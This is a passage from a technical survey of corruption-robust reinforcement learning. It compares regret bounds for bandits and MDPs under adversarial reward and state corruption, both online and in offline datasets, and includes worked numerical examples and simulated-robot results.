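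Neither algorithm requires the budgets as input, but both are impractical because they have to go through the list of policies. Their guarantees are also informative only for very large T. In the example with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the factor in front of √T is 10⁸, so the bound is vacuous until T reaches about 10¹⁴.

### False states and a matching lower bound

In *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) obtained the additive rate against a strong adversary with CR-MVP, an efficient algorithm that is given C. Their adversary waits until the learner has acted, then decides whether to replace the reward and next state that the learner observes. Zhang (2021), in seminar slides about this work with the same title, explains that the true state does not change, so the learner acts on a false state but earns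 the reward for the true one. Zhang's examples are a robot whose camera images an adversary has altered and a car that reports a false position to clear its lane.

A false state does more than spoil a record. It also files the record under the wrong pair, so the learner's count n for a pair may be off by as much as C. CR-MVP therefore trusts only n − C of the records. With rewards that total at most 1 per episode, the leading corruption part of its bonus is

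2·min{2C/|n − C|, 1}.

Roughly the first 3C visits to a state-action pair get the largest bonus. After that, the bonus shrinks as C/n, where n is the number of visits, and the total bonus for each pair is again of order C·log T. The regret is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC. This has the same form as the regret with the simpler bonus of Lykouris and colleagues, but it depends on H only through logarithmic factors.

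The definition of C varies between sources. The slides by Wu and colleagues define it as the number of corrupted time steps, while the abstract of the published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021), defines it as the number of corrupted episodes. The two can differ by a factor of H, which matters because the claimed bound depends on H only through logarithms.

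The corruption term is the best possible. For a bandit with A arms, Wu and colleagues prove that regret of order AC is unavoidable once T ≥ 2AC, again because the adversary can hide the best arm. Zhang gives the corresponding lower bound for MDPs, which is of order SAC for T ≥ 2SAC. An MDP can contain a bandit with about SA arms, since the learner may have to find the right state and then the right action in it.

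The same theorem has a use that involves no adversary. In a block MDP, the learner sees a rich observation such as an image, and a hidden state generates it. Suppose a learned decoder guesses the hidden state and is wrong with probability ε. Its mistakes have the same effect as an adversary that replaces states, with C of order εHT. Training the decoder takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, so the regret is of order

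poly(H, S, A)/ε + εSAHT + √(SAT).

Choosing ε of order 1/√T makes every term of order √T. According to the published abstract, this was the first efficient algorithm with a √T rate for block MDPs.

Later in 2021, Wei and colleagues achieved the same rate without knowing C, against a weak adversary. Their method runs copies of the enlarged-bonus algorithm with different guesses of C and drops the copies that perform too poorly. The table compares the results, leaving out logarithms and factors of S, A and H.

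| Algorithm | Adversary | Learner knows C | Efficient | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged bonus, Lykouris and colleagues | weak | yes | yes | √T + C |
| SUPERVISED.C, Lykouris and colleagues, 2019 | weak | no | yes | (1+C)√T + C² |
| BARBAR-RL, Chen and colleagues, 2021 | weak | no | no | √T + (1+C_P)(C_P+C_R) |
| Policy elimination, Chen and colleagues, 2021 | strong | no | no | √T + C_R² + C_P² |
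| CR-MVP, Wu and colleagues, 2021 | strong | yes | yes | √T + C |
| Model selection, Wei and colleagues, 2021 | weak | no | yes | √T + C |

For worst-case regret, the bound in the last row supersedes those in the second and third. The comparison is less clear for gap-dependent regret. Wei and colleagues prove a bound of min{1/Δ, √T} + C, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policy. This gap can be far smaller than the gaps between actions. If a wrong action loses 0.1 in a state that the best policy reaches once in a thousand episodes, an otherwise optimal policy that takes this action is worse by only 0.0001. Then 1/Δ is 10,000, while the action's own gap adds only H/0.1 to G, which is 100 for H = 10. Wei and colleagues left open whether min{G, √T} + C is achievable.

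### Large state spaces

All of these bounds grow with the number of states S, so they don't help when S is huge. In a linear MDP, the learner can instead use least-squares value iteration. Working backward from the last step, it fits the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state as a linear function of φ(s, a). As in LinUCB, it adds a bonus that is large in directions it has hardly explored.

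The method also inherits LinUCB's weakness, and its ordinary version can have regret of order √(CT), as Wei and colleagues show. Lykouris and colleagues extended SUPERVISED.C to linear MDPs in 2020, with an efficient algorithm that is not told C. Its regret is of order

(1 + C)·√((d³ + dA)T) + C²√(dT),

without powers of H. The last term exceeds T once C passes about T^(1/4), so the algorithm tolerates at most about 32 corrupted episodes in a million.

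In 2021 Wei and colleagues improved this to √((1+C)T), again with an efficient algorithm that does not need C as an input. When C is given, their version of least-squares value iteration has regret of order √(d³T) plus d times the root-mean-square measure. If d = 10 and the adversary changes 100 of a million episodes by 1 each, the two terms are about 32,000 and 100,000. They also obtained √T + C for linear MDPs, but the algorithm is impractical to compute and its regret bound scales poorly with d.

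Ye and colleagues reached the additive rate in 2022 by carrying over the weights of CW-OFUL, which count an observation less the more uncertain its direction is. They did this for nonlinear functions as well, where there is no matrix V to measure uncertainty. In essence, their measure asks how much two functions can differ at a new point z when they nearly agree on the data so far:

|f(z) − g(z)| / √(λ + Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²),

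taking the largest value over the functions the learner considers possible. For linear functions and a suitable penalty, this is the familiar ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}.

The dimension d also needs a replacement. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points in which each point can still surprise the learner, in the sense that two functions may agree closely on all earlier points and yet differ noticeably on this one. It is about d for linear functions and about d² for quadratic ones, up to logarithms. Write D for the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps and N for the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely. The regret is then of order

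√(TH·D·log N) + D·C.

This was the first additive bound for MDPs with general function classes. It holds against a strong adversary. The corruption budget C limits the corruption at each step h separately and counts only corruption at the state-action pairs the learner visits. The learner must know C to set the weights.

Moving from bandits to MDPs requires more than new weights, because the bonus at step h + 1 becomes part of the target that the learner fits at step h. Both the bonus and its weights depend on the data, so the proof has to hold for every bonus that could arise, and there may be far too many of these. Ye and colleagues limit the number of possible bonuses by computing the uncertainty from a small subsample of the data, or by using a different measure of dimension when the functions have a suitable linear structure.

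The result requires the function class to contain the exact one-step backup of any value function. The algorithm is efficient only when the weighted regression is easy to solve, as it is for linear functions but not in general. Wei and colleagues had covered a broader family of MDPs, but their bound becomes √((1+C)T) in the worst case and their planning step is intractable in general, so neither result implies the other.

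A learner can also estimate the transition function and then plan with the estimated model. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* applied uncertainty weighting to this approach in 2024 and again obtained a regret bound of √T + C. It assumes that the learner knows the rewards, so all the corruption is in the transitions.

The factor D in front of C is also close to necessary. An MDP can consist of a separate bandit problem with d orthogonal actions at each of its H steps. A strong adversary with a budget of C per step can then force regret of order dC in each problem, or HdC in total, if the run is long enough for it to use its budget. For linear functions D is about Hd, so the upper bound of Ye and colleagues matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If C instead denotes the total budget over all steps, the lower bound becomes dC.

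Large gaps can reduce the clean part of the regret in linear MDPs too. For uncorrupted linear MDPs, He, Zhou and Gu proved in 2021 an upper bound of order d³H⁵·log(T)/Δ and a lower bound of order dH/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between actions. The bounds for corrupted linear MDPs that Wei and colleagues list, including their own, all contain a √T term however large the gaps are.

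## When the learner does not know the budget

CW-OFUL and CR-MVP achieve additive regret bounds against a strong adversary, but both need C as an input. As before, C adds up the changes to the chosen actions, and C∞ adds up the largest change to any action in each round. Without knowing C, no learner can achieve regret of order √T + C for every C at once against a strong adversary, which sees the action before choosing its corruption. A learner that randomises can do so against a weak adversary, which chooses its corruption without seeing the action.

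### How the best action can stay hidden

He et al. (2022) proved that this obstacle exists in d dimensions, extending a two-dimensional argument by Bogunovic et al. The result applies to any learner whose average regret on uncorrupted problems is at most R.

1. In the first problem there are d orthogonal actions and no noise. Action 1 pays 1/4 and the others pay 1/8. Each pull of another action loses 1/8, so the learner makes at most 8R such pulls on average. At least one of these actions, call it b, gets at most 8R/(d − 1) of them on average, and therefore at most 16R/(d − 1) with probability at least one half.
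2. The second problem is the same except that b pays 3/8, which makes it the best action.
3. Whenever the learner pulls b in the second problem, the adversary reports 1/8, using 1/4 of a unit. While its budget lasts, the learner sees what it would have seen in the first problem and makes the same choices.
4. A budget of 4R/(d − 1) covers 16R/(d − 1) pulls. With probability at least one half the learner never makes more than that, so it never sees a true reward from b and loses 1/8 in almost every round.

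The budget the adversary needs does not depend on the gap Δ. If each wrong pull loses Δ, the learner can make about R/Δ of them while keeping its regret to R, and the adversary uses about 2Δ of its budget to falsify each one. The total is of order R, or R/d when the learner spreads its wrong pulls over d − 1 actions.

With d = 10, a million rounds and R = 10,000, which is d√T without constants, an adversary with about 4,400 units of corruption can push the learner's regret above 120,000 with probability at least one half. For a learner that knows C, the bound d√T + dC is about 54,000 at this budget. That learner tries apparently bad actions more often, which raises its regret on clean data. A learner that does not know C cannot tell how much of this extra exploration to do.

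*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* restated the obstacle in 2026 with Gaussian noise. The adversary shifts the hidden action's reward by a constant without changing the noise, so the learner sees ordinary noisy rewards with the wrong mean. The obstacle applies to generalized linear bandits because they include linear bandits with Gaussian noise as a special case. It also applies to bounds that hold only with high probability, because a failure probability of 1/T² adds almost nothing to the average regret. The paper's algorithm therefore takes a budget as input, which can be any upper bound on C.

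### Budgets of order log T and √T

A learner with logarithmic clean regret has R of order log T, so a budget of that order can defeat it. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) prove this for K arms in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*. If a learner's clean regret is of order Σ log(T)/Δ(a), a strong adversary with an expected budget of order K·log T can make it play a suboptimal arm in a constant fraction of rounds. If the clean regret grows with a higher power of log T, so does the budget in their theorem.

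They also prove, conversely, that UCB's regret still grows more slowly than T if the corruption is at most (log T)^(1−ε) for some ε > 0. The corruption needed to defeat UCB is therefore of order log T. The proof uses the fact that, from some round onward, UCB has pulled every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, even if the rewards are completely falsified, as long as they stay between 0 and 1. With two arms and a million rounds, that is 13 pulls. Corruption far smaller than the number of pulls hardly changes an arm's average.

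This protection is weak. At ε = ¼, the theorem covers only about 7 units of corruption over a million rounds and still allows regret of order T^(3/4). The attack on UCB1 in the two-arm example used about 67 units, roughly five times log T.

A learner with the optimal worst-case rate is safer but still vulnerable. For linear bandits that rate is d√T, so a budget of order R/d is of order √T, and by the lower bound regret can then be proportional to T. This rules out a bound of √T + C, which would be only 2√T at C = √T, but not √T + C², which reaches T at that budget. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe the C² term as unavoidable against a strong adversary.

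In August 2024, Wang and colleagues expressed the trade-off as a condition on exponents. If a learner that is not told C has regret of order T^α + C^β, with α between ½ and 1, then β must be at least 1/α. Accepting a clean regret of T^(3/4) would allow β to be 4/3. Over a million rounds, raising α from ½ to ¾ would increase both the largest budget the learner could tolerate and its clean regret from 1,000 to about 31,600.

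Better feedback can remove this obstacle. Rangi and colleagues let the learner request verified rewards, which the adversary cannot corrupt. With no limit on verifications, an expected number of order log T is sufficient and necessary to restore logarithmic regret, however large C is. If verifications are capped at B, their result covers only a weak adversary and gives regret of order min{C∞, T/√B}, ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds and B = 10,000, verification improves on the usual linear term only once C∞ exceeds 10,000.

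### Guessing a fixed tolerance

The simplest approach is to assume a budget C̄ and run an algorithm for known C with C̄ in place of C. The two-arm example with means 0.6 and 0.5 shows the effect of a wrong guess. The learner widens its intervals by C̄/n. From the first round, the adversary sets the better arm's rewards to zero until it has used 500 units of corruption or the learner has discarded the arm.

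| Assumed budget C̄ | Regret without corruption | Regret under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,300 | 99,900 |
| 500 | 2,740 | 3,450 |
| 5,000 | 13,900 | 14,500 |

With C̄ = 50, the learner discards the better arm after about 790 pulls of each arm, by which point the adversary has used 475 units of corruption. Guessing ten times too low multiplies the regret under attack by 29, compared with about four for guessing ten times too high.

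For linear bandits, He et al. prove that CW-OFUL with an assumed budget C̄ has regret of order d√T + dC̄ whenever C ≤ C̄. For larger C, they give only the trivial bound of order T. They suggest C̄ = √T, which at most doubles the worst-case bound. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is 20,000 for every C up to 1,000. This improves on a 2021 method for unknown budgets, which has regret of order C²·d√T. In the same example, that bound is no better than the trivial one once C reaches 10.

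CW-OFUL loses its protection suddenly above C̄, and the lower bound shows that no learner with the same clean regret can do much better. With C̄ = R/d, CW-OFUL has clean regret of about R and tolerates a budget of R/d, and a budget of that order is enough to make every learner with clean regret R fail. The threshold can be raised only by accepting more regret on clean data.

When gaps are large, setting C̄ = √T increases regret substantially. In the two-arm example, C̄ = 1,000 raises the clean regret from 1,100 to about 4,100.

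### Bounds that worsen gradually

Wang and colleagues studied bandits with K arms and a strong adversary, and looked for learners whose guarantee weakens gradually as C grows. Their results are below, with logarithmic factors omitted from the worst-case bounds.

| | C known | C unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Σ log(T)/Δ(a) + KC, or √(KT) + KC | √(KT) + KC² |
| Multiplicative | √(KT(1 + C)) | √(KC)·T^(2/3), or KC√T |
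| Lower bound | √(KT) + KC | T^α + C^β needs β ≥ 1/α; T^α·C^β needs β ≥ 1/α − 1 |

The additive algorithm for unknown C works in phases that double in length. Its assumed budget starts at √T/K and later halves each phase, reaching about 1 at the end. Longer phases need less protection because each surviving arm gets at least L/K pulls in a phase of L rounds, so a budget of C can shift its average by at most CK/L.

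While the assumed budget is above C, the learner keeps the best arm. Once it falls below C, the learner may discard the best arm, but only for one that is worse by at most about 2CK/L. The assumed budget then takes about log₂ C more phases to fall to 1, so at most about C·L rounds remain. The extra regret is therefore at most of order (CK/L)·CL = KC².

The factor K is also correct where the bound becomes trivial. The argument in He et al. uses orthogonal actions, so it applies to an ordinary bandit with d = K. An adversary with a budget of order √(T/K) can then defeat a learner whose clean regret is √(KT), and KC² reaches T at a budget of the same order.

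For the multiplicative bounds, Wang and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of the known-budget learner, with guesses of the budget set to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use a general-purpose algorithm for adversarial bandits to choose among them. Obtaining the rate KC√T this way in effect squares whatever multiplies √T. They start from the bound √(KT(1 + C)), although it is worse than the additive one for small C, because squaring √C gives only C, while starting from a factor of C would give C². Both multiplicative guarantees bound only the average regret.

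With ten arms and a million rounds, the additive bound is about 4,200 at C = 10, and both multiplicative bounds, √(KC)·T^(2/3) and KC√T, are 100,000. Above about C = 215, √(KC)·T^(2/3) is the smallest of the three. At C = 500 it is about 707,000, while the additive bound is vacuous. From C = 1,000 onward, all three are vacuous. KC√T is at least half the additive bound until both are vacuous, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

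### Why a weak adversary cannot use the same trick

The strong adversary in the proof needs only a small budget because it corrupts rewards only when the learner pulls b. Suppose a learner's clean regret is 1,000 and each wrong pull loses 1/8, so that it pulls b at most 8,000 times in a million rounds. A strong adversary can falsify all of those pulls with 2,000 units of corruption, or 1/4 per pull. If the learner instead draws b at random with probability 0.8% in every round, a weak adversary does not know which rounds matter, so it has to lower b's reward by 1/4 in all of them, for a total of 250,000. The weak adversary's budget is therefore proportional to T, and linear regret at such a budget is compatible with a bound of √T + C∞.

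The learner must randomise for this to work, because a weak adversary can make C∞ equal to C against a deterministic learner. It must also keep exploring, because if it chooses between b and another action by coin flip for the first 16,000 rounds and never tries b again, the adversary needs only 4,000 units of corruption to hide b's value permanently.

### Choosing among guesses

The elimination race and BARBAR exploit this randomness for multi-armed bandits. In 2021 Wei and colleagues found a way to exploit it with almost any algorithm that works when the budget is known. Their method, COBE, treats each guess of the budget as a model of the world and drops guesses that are inconsistent with the rewards it collects. The base algorithm must have regret of order √T + θ, up to problem-dependent factors, whenever the corruption it encounters is at most θ.

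1. The learner starts one copy of the base algorithm for each guess g, 2g, 4g and so on up to about T. The list could begin at 1, but COBE begins with g near √T.
2. In each round it draws one copy at random. The copy with guess g has a probability of about ½, and the next ones have ¼, ⅛ and so on. Only the copy it draws chooses an action and learns from the reward.
3. As in the elimination race, a copy with probability p meets only about p·C∞ of the corruption. It therefore needs to tolerate only p times its guess, plus an allowance for chance. Since the probabilities halve as the guesses double, this tolerance is about the same for every copy.
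4. After each round the learner divides the total reward of each copy by the copy's probability, which estimates what the copy would have earned if it had acted all the time. If a copy with a smaller guess trails one with a larger guess by more than their regret bounds and chance can explain, the test fails.
5. The learner then discards the smallest guess, doubles g and starts again with fresh copies.

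With high probability, the test does not fail as long as the corruption so far is at most g, because every copy's guess is then high enough for its regret bound to hold. A failure is therefore evidence that g is too small.

Suppose C∞ = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, so that g starts at 1,024. The first sufficient guess is 16,384. Its copy acts in one round out of 32 and encounters about 310 units of corruption, which is below its tolerance of at least 640. The copy with guess 1,024 acts in half of the rounds and may encounter 5,000 units, with about the same tolerance. The adversary may well mislead this copy, but the test removes it if its rewards fall far enough behind those of the reliable copy.

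Until that happens, the test also limits the damage. The reliable copy has a probability p of order g/C∞ and regret of order √(pT) + g over the rounds in which it acts. Dividing by p gives the shortfall the test allows the other copies, apart from further terms of the same order:

√(T/p) + g/p, which is of order √(T·C∞/g) + C∞.

If g started at 1, the first term would be √(C∞·T), which is multiplicative. With g at least √T, the term is at most √(√T·C∞), the geometric mean of √T and C∞, which is no larger than their sum. The regret is of order √T + C∞, up to logarithms. Starting at √T does not worsen this order because the bound already contains √T.

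Earlier methods of this type, known as regret balancing, chose their copies by a fixed rule, so each copy had to tolerate the whole guessed budget. In COBE, each copy has to tolerate only a share p of it, but COBE loses this advantage against a strong adversary, as the elimination race does.

### Keeping regret small when the gap is large

COBE does not achieve logarithmic regret, because it starts by guessing that there are √T units of corruption. A smaller starting guess would not fix this, because comparing copies by their rewards generally adds regret of order √T, even if each copy alone would do much better. G-COBE, from the same paper, avoids most of these comparisons by finding a candidate for the best policy early and then mostly playing it.

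For a given smallest guess g, the learner first runs the copies for a limited time and takes as its candidate the policy that the copy with guess g plays most often. If g is large enough compared with 1/Δ + C∞, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policy, the candidate is the best policy with high probability. The learner then plays the candidate in most rounds. In the others it runs COBE on the remaining policies and keeps an estimate of how far they fall short of the candidate. Whenever the measured difference clearly differs from this estimate, the learner changes the estimate by a factor of 1.25 and adjusts how often it checks. If the candidate's lead becomes too small, the learner abandons it, doubles g and searches again. Once g reaches order √T, the learner switches to plain COBE for the rest of the run.

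This procedure gives the min{1/Δ, √T} + C∞ bound already stated for MDPs, provided the best policy is unique. The constants are large. With a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the 1/Δ term becomes smaller than the √T term only after about four billion rounds, even with the smallest constants the theorem allows.

### Action sets that change over time

The d^4.5·√T + d⁴·C∞ bound of Wei and colleagues for linear bandits with changing action sets also comes from COBE. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) improves this to d√T + d^(3/2)·C∞, up to logarithmic factors, when the action sets follow a Markov chain that the learner does not influence. An example is the set of sensors a tracking system can choose from as a vehicle moves. A 2023 paper had proved the same rate for action sets drawn independently each round.

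Their method turns the problem into one with a fixed action set. Each possible parameter θ defines one artificial action, the average of the actions that look best under θ over the chain's long-run distribution. An algorithm for fixed action sets picks one of these artificial actions, and the learner plays the available action that is best under the corresponding θ. Neighbouring rounds resemble each other, which would bias the estimates, so the learner passes each reward to the algorithm only after a delay. In Buyukkalayci and colleagues' vehicle-tracking data, the chain's distance from its long-run distribution shrinks by a factor of about 0.8 per round, so the theory requires a delay of at least 70 rounds for a run of one million rounds. The experiments include noise and a wrong linear model but no adversary.

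The comparison with Wei and colleagues leaves out a stronger bound. As He and colleagues remarked in 2022, COBE also works with CW-OFUL as its base algorithm. This gives d√T + d·C∞ for unknown C∞, even when the action sets change arbitrarily. With d = 10, a million rounds and C∞ = 1,000, that bound is 20,000, compared with about 41,600 for the Markovian result and more than 41 million for the bound that the Markovian result improves on.

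## Corrupted offline datasets

An offline learner must choose a policy from a fixed dataset in which some records may be false. Unlike an online learner, it cannot repeat an action to check a suspicious reward. The adversary's best target is therefore the rarest records, and how well the data cover the MDP matters as much as how many records are false.

### Counting false records

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the ε-contamination model from robust statistics to offline datasets. The clean dataset contains N tuples (s, a, r, s′), with state–action pairs drawn from a fixed distribution ν. The adversary inspects all the tuples, including their noise, and replaces any εN of them with tuples of its choice. The learner receives the resulting dataset without knowing which tuples were replaced.

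*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* instead measures the size of the changes. It defines ζ as the sum, over every step of the n recorded episodes, of the change in the Bellman operator at the recorded state–action pair. This total is the offline counterpart of C, which counts only what the learner visits. The dataset has N = nH tuples. Rewards total at most 1 per episode, so each tuple adds at most about 1 to ζ once the learner has clipped implausible values. Hence ζ is at most εnH, and the paper converts between the measures with ε = ζ/(nH).

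The conversion between ε, the fraction of tuples changed, and ζ, the total size of the changes, is exact only when every change is as large as possible. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 episodes of 10 steps each, or 100,000 tuples. Replacing 1,000 of them gives ε = 1% and a ζ of up to 1,000. If instead every reward is off by 0.001, ε is 100% but ζ is only 100.

The adversaries also act at different times. Under ε-contamination, the adversary edits a finished dataset. In the 2023 model, it changes the reward and next state during collection, after the collector has acted, so one false transition alters which states the rest of the episode visits. The later tuples in that episode are still genuine draws from the MDP, so they add nothing to ζ.

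### What additive means for a fixed dataset

An additive offline bound has the form

suboptimality ≤ a/√N + b·ε,

where a and b depend on the problem but not on N or ε. The first term is the statistical error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the corruption error, and more data with the same share of false tuples does not reduce it. With a = b = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.02 for 10,000 tuples and 0.011 for a million, and it never falls below 0.01.

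Dividing the online bound √T + C by T gives this bound, with C/T corresponding to ε. Dividing √(CT) by T gives √ε, so an offline bound containing √ε corresponds to a multiplicative online bound.

If the total corruption ζ is fixed, rather than the corrupted share of the dataset, the corruption error is proportional to ζ/n and shrinks faster than the statistical error as the dataset grows.

### The rarest pair

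Zhang and colleagues prove that the corruption error is at least of order dHε in a linear MDP with d features and rewards of up to 1 per step. The proof uses a finite MDP, where d = SA. Some state–action pair appears in at most N/d of the N tuples in the dataset. If the adversary uses its whole budget of εN tuples on this pair, it can falsify a fraction dε of the pair's tuples.

The states in the proof form a tree, and the learner can reach any leaf in about half an episode and then stay there. The rarest pair, A, and another pair, B, are both at leaves.

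1. In world 1, B pays 1 with probability dε/2 at each step and every other pair pays nothing.
2. World 2 is the same, except that A pays 1 with probability dε.
3. In world 2, A's records contain about dε × N/d = εN ones. The adversary changes them all to zeros.

The learner cannot tell the datasets apart. If its policy spends a share p of the remaining steps on B and the rest on A, it loses (1 − p)·dε/2 per step in world 1 and p·dε/2 in world 2. These losses add up to dε/2, so at least one is dε/4 or more. Over about H/2 steps, the loss is of order dHε. Because the number of ones in A's records varies by chance, the theorem holds with probability at least ¼.

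Suppose the dataset has 100,000 tuples, 1,000 for each of 100 pairs, and ε = 0.1%. The adversary can replace 100 tuples, which is a tenth of A's records. B gives a reward of 1 with probability 5% in both worlds, and A does so with probability 10% in world 2. If 17 of 20 steps remain after the learner reaches a leaf, the best policy in world 2 earns 1.70 per episode. A learner that trusts the corrupted data plays B and earns 0.85, half as much.

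With ε = 1%, the adversary could rewrite every record of A. Robust learning is therefore impossible in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε. This holds for every data distribution ν, including one the learner designs without knowing the MDP, and the adversary only needs to falsify rewards.

Estimating a single mean vector from contaminated data is much easier, because the best possible error does not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learner having to estimate a separate mean reward for each of the SA pairs, which lets the adversary attack whichever pair has the least data. They also contrasted their result with online learning, where the best lower bound they knew had no factor of d. That contrast has since disappeared, because a strong online adversary can force regret of order SAC, or SAε per episode.

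### Robust regression when the data cover everything

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is a robust version of least-squares value iteration. It splits the data at random into H parts, one for each step, so that the value estimate for step h + 1 is independent of the records used at step h. It replaces ordinary least squares with a regression method that tolerates arbitrary corruption in a fraction ε of the records. It adds no bonus and picks the action with the highest fitted value in each state.

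Full coverage means that the matrix E[φφᵀ], averaged over the clean data, has a smallest eigenvalue of at least ξ > 0. In a finite MDP this eigenvalue is the share of the rarest pair. It can never exceed 1/d when the feature vectors have length at most 1. Under full coverage, the corruption error is of order

(σ + H)·H²·ε/ξ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. With ξ near 1/d and moderate noise, this is dH³ε, which is linear in ε and too large by a factor of H² compared with the lower bound.

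The algorithm does not need ε or ξ as an input, provided that the regression method doesn't need them either. However, the factor H² makes the bound large. With 100 pairs and 20 steps, even ignoring constants, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only if ε is under about 1/40,000, which is two or three false tuples in 100,000.

### Pessimism when coverage is partial

Real datasets rarely cover everything, so Zhang and colleagues also compare the learner with any policy π̃ that the data cover, optimal or not. For each direction in feature space, they take the ratio of how strongly π̃ explores it to how strongly the data do, and κ is the largest of these ratios. In a finite MDP, this is the κ of the clean offline rate, with π̃ in place of the optimal policy.

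As on clean data, the learner is pessimistic and subtracts a penalty from every fitted value. Leaving out the statistical part and factors of d, the penalty is

H√ε·‖φ(s, a)‖_{Λ⁻¹},

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ over the corrupted data plus a multiple of the identity that includes ε. The resulting corruption error is of order dH²√(κε) for moderate noise.

The square root arises because, when some directions have little data, robust regression can bound only the squared prediction error averaged over the data, not the error in each coefficient. This bound is of order H²ε. If all of the error falls on one pair that makes up a share ν of the data, then ν·(error)² is of order H²ε, so the error on that pair is of order H√(ε/ν).

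In a finite MDP, partial coverage alone doesn't force a loss that grows with the square root of ε. If εN of a pair's νN records are false, the pair's average shifts by about Hε/ν, as in the enlarged bonus of Lykouris and colleagues. With ν = 10% and ε = 0.1%, this shift is 0.01H, while the square-root penalty is 0.1H. If ε is known, the learner can subtract Hε/ν, capped at H, from each pair's average. Weighted by how often π̃ visits each pair, this subtraction is at most κHε per pair, so the total loss over SA pairs and H steps is of order κSAH²ε.

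Choosing between the two penalties is harder with general linear features. Zhang and colleagues simulated both with a million records in three dimensions and ε = 1%. The older penalty stayed close to the largest error an adversary could cause when coverage was good, but rose steeply as one direction became rare. The square-root penalty was looser when coverage was good, but stayed bounded as that direction became rare. Neither was tight, and Zhang and colleagues left open how the penalty should depend on ε.

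### Why the learner must know ε

The penalty uses ε, and Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, every method needs the value of ε. Their example is a two-armed bandit, which can be read as a clinical dataset of 10,000 patients. In this dataset, 100 patients received a new drug and all recovered. The other 9,900 received the standard drug, and half recovered.

These records may be genuine, in which case the new drug always works. Or the new drug may never work, and an adversary with ε = 1% rewrote all 100 of its records. A learner whose error vanishes on clean data must recommend the new drug, because the records may be clean. If they were rewritten, this recommendation lowers the recovery rate by ½, even though the data cover the best drug in that case almost perfectly.

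A learner that knows ε could be 1% recommends the standard drug. If the new drug really works, this choice also loses ½, but the guarantee allows for that loss because the new drug has only 1% of the records, so κ is 100 and κε is 1. Any upper bound on ε can replace the exact value.

The theorem covers every ε up to ½. It is consistent with the result for full coverage, whose guarantee of order ε/ξ becomes order 1 if one drug has only a share ε of the records. An online learner could settle the question by giving the new drug to more patients, unless a strong adversary falsified those results too.

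### Weighting stored records

The uncertainty weights of CW-OFUL, which limit the influence of observations in little-explored directions, also work on stored data. Online, the learner can compute these weights one after another because each depends only on earlier rounds. This is not possible offline, where each weight depends on the whole dataset, including the weights of all the other records.

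The 2023 algorithm, CR-PEVI, finds the weights by iteration. It starts with all weights at 1, computes every record's uncertainty, lowers the weights accordingly and repeats. Lowering the weights raises the uncertainty, so the weights can only fall, and they converge because they have a positive lower limit. The algorithm stops when no weight falls by more than a factor of 2 in one pass, because the proof works with weights that are correct up to this factor.

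In an example with a finite MDP, each record's weight is 0.01 divided by the uncertainty of its state-action pair, capped at 1. That uncertainty is 1/√(1 + W), where W is the total weight of the pair's records. For a pair with 100 records, the weight falls to 0.10 in the first pass, 0.033 in the second and 0.021 in the third, when the iteration stops, so the 100 records together count as about two. With more passes, the weight would approach 0.016. The records of a pair with 10,000 records keep full weight.

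The learner then runs pessimistic value iteration with these weights. For a linear MDP whose data explore every direction about equally well, the suboptimality is of order

H·d^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n.

With d = 10, H = 10, a million episodes and ζ = 1,000, the statistical error is about 0.32 and the corruption error is 0.01, where the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The paper adapts the construction of Zhang and colleagues to prove a matching lower bound of order dζ/n, which holds even if the learner knows ζ.

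*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* presents this as an improvement on a corruption error of order d√(ζ/n), which would be 0.32 in the same example. That comparison is generous to the new method, because Zhang and colleagues proved the square-root bound for partial coverage, while the dζ/n term requires well-explored data, for which they already had a linear term. With partial coverage, the new corruption error is also linear in ζ, but ζ multiplies a coverage coefficient that contains the weights, which themselves depend on ζ. The clearer gains are that the method handles nonlinear function classes and corruption made up of many small changes.

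The theory requires ζ as an input. For practical use, the paper suggests either tuning the weighting threshold or setting it proportional to 1/√n. The second option keeps the error at the same order as with clean data for ζ up to about √n.

### Tests on simulated robots

The same paper tests a neural-network version called UWMSG on three simulated robots that learn to run or hop: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. UWMSG measures uncertainty by how much ten networks disagree about the value of each action. It computes the weights in a single pass instead of running the full iteration. The main comparison is MSG, a 2022 method that is identical except that it weights all records equally.

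Four attacks corrupt between 10% and 30% of the tuples. Random reward attacks replace rewards with draws between −30 and 30, and random dynamics attacks add noise to the next state. Adversarial reward attacks flip the sign of the reward and multiply it by 3 to 5. Adversarial dynamics attacks shift the next state in the direction that most lowers its estimated value. The table gives the average total reward over ten training runs, with UWMSG first and MSG second.

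| Attack | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward | 7,300 / 4,340 | 2,190 / 539 | 2,021 / 1,600 |
| Random dynamics | 1,425 / 213 | 2,279 / 2,123 | 2,116 / 1,553 |
| Adversarial reward | 1,017 / 243 | 1,433 / 606 | 751 / 651 |
| Adversarial dynamics | 4,144 / −87 | 946 / 506 | 931 / 718 |

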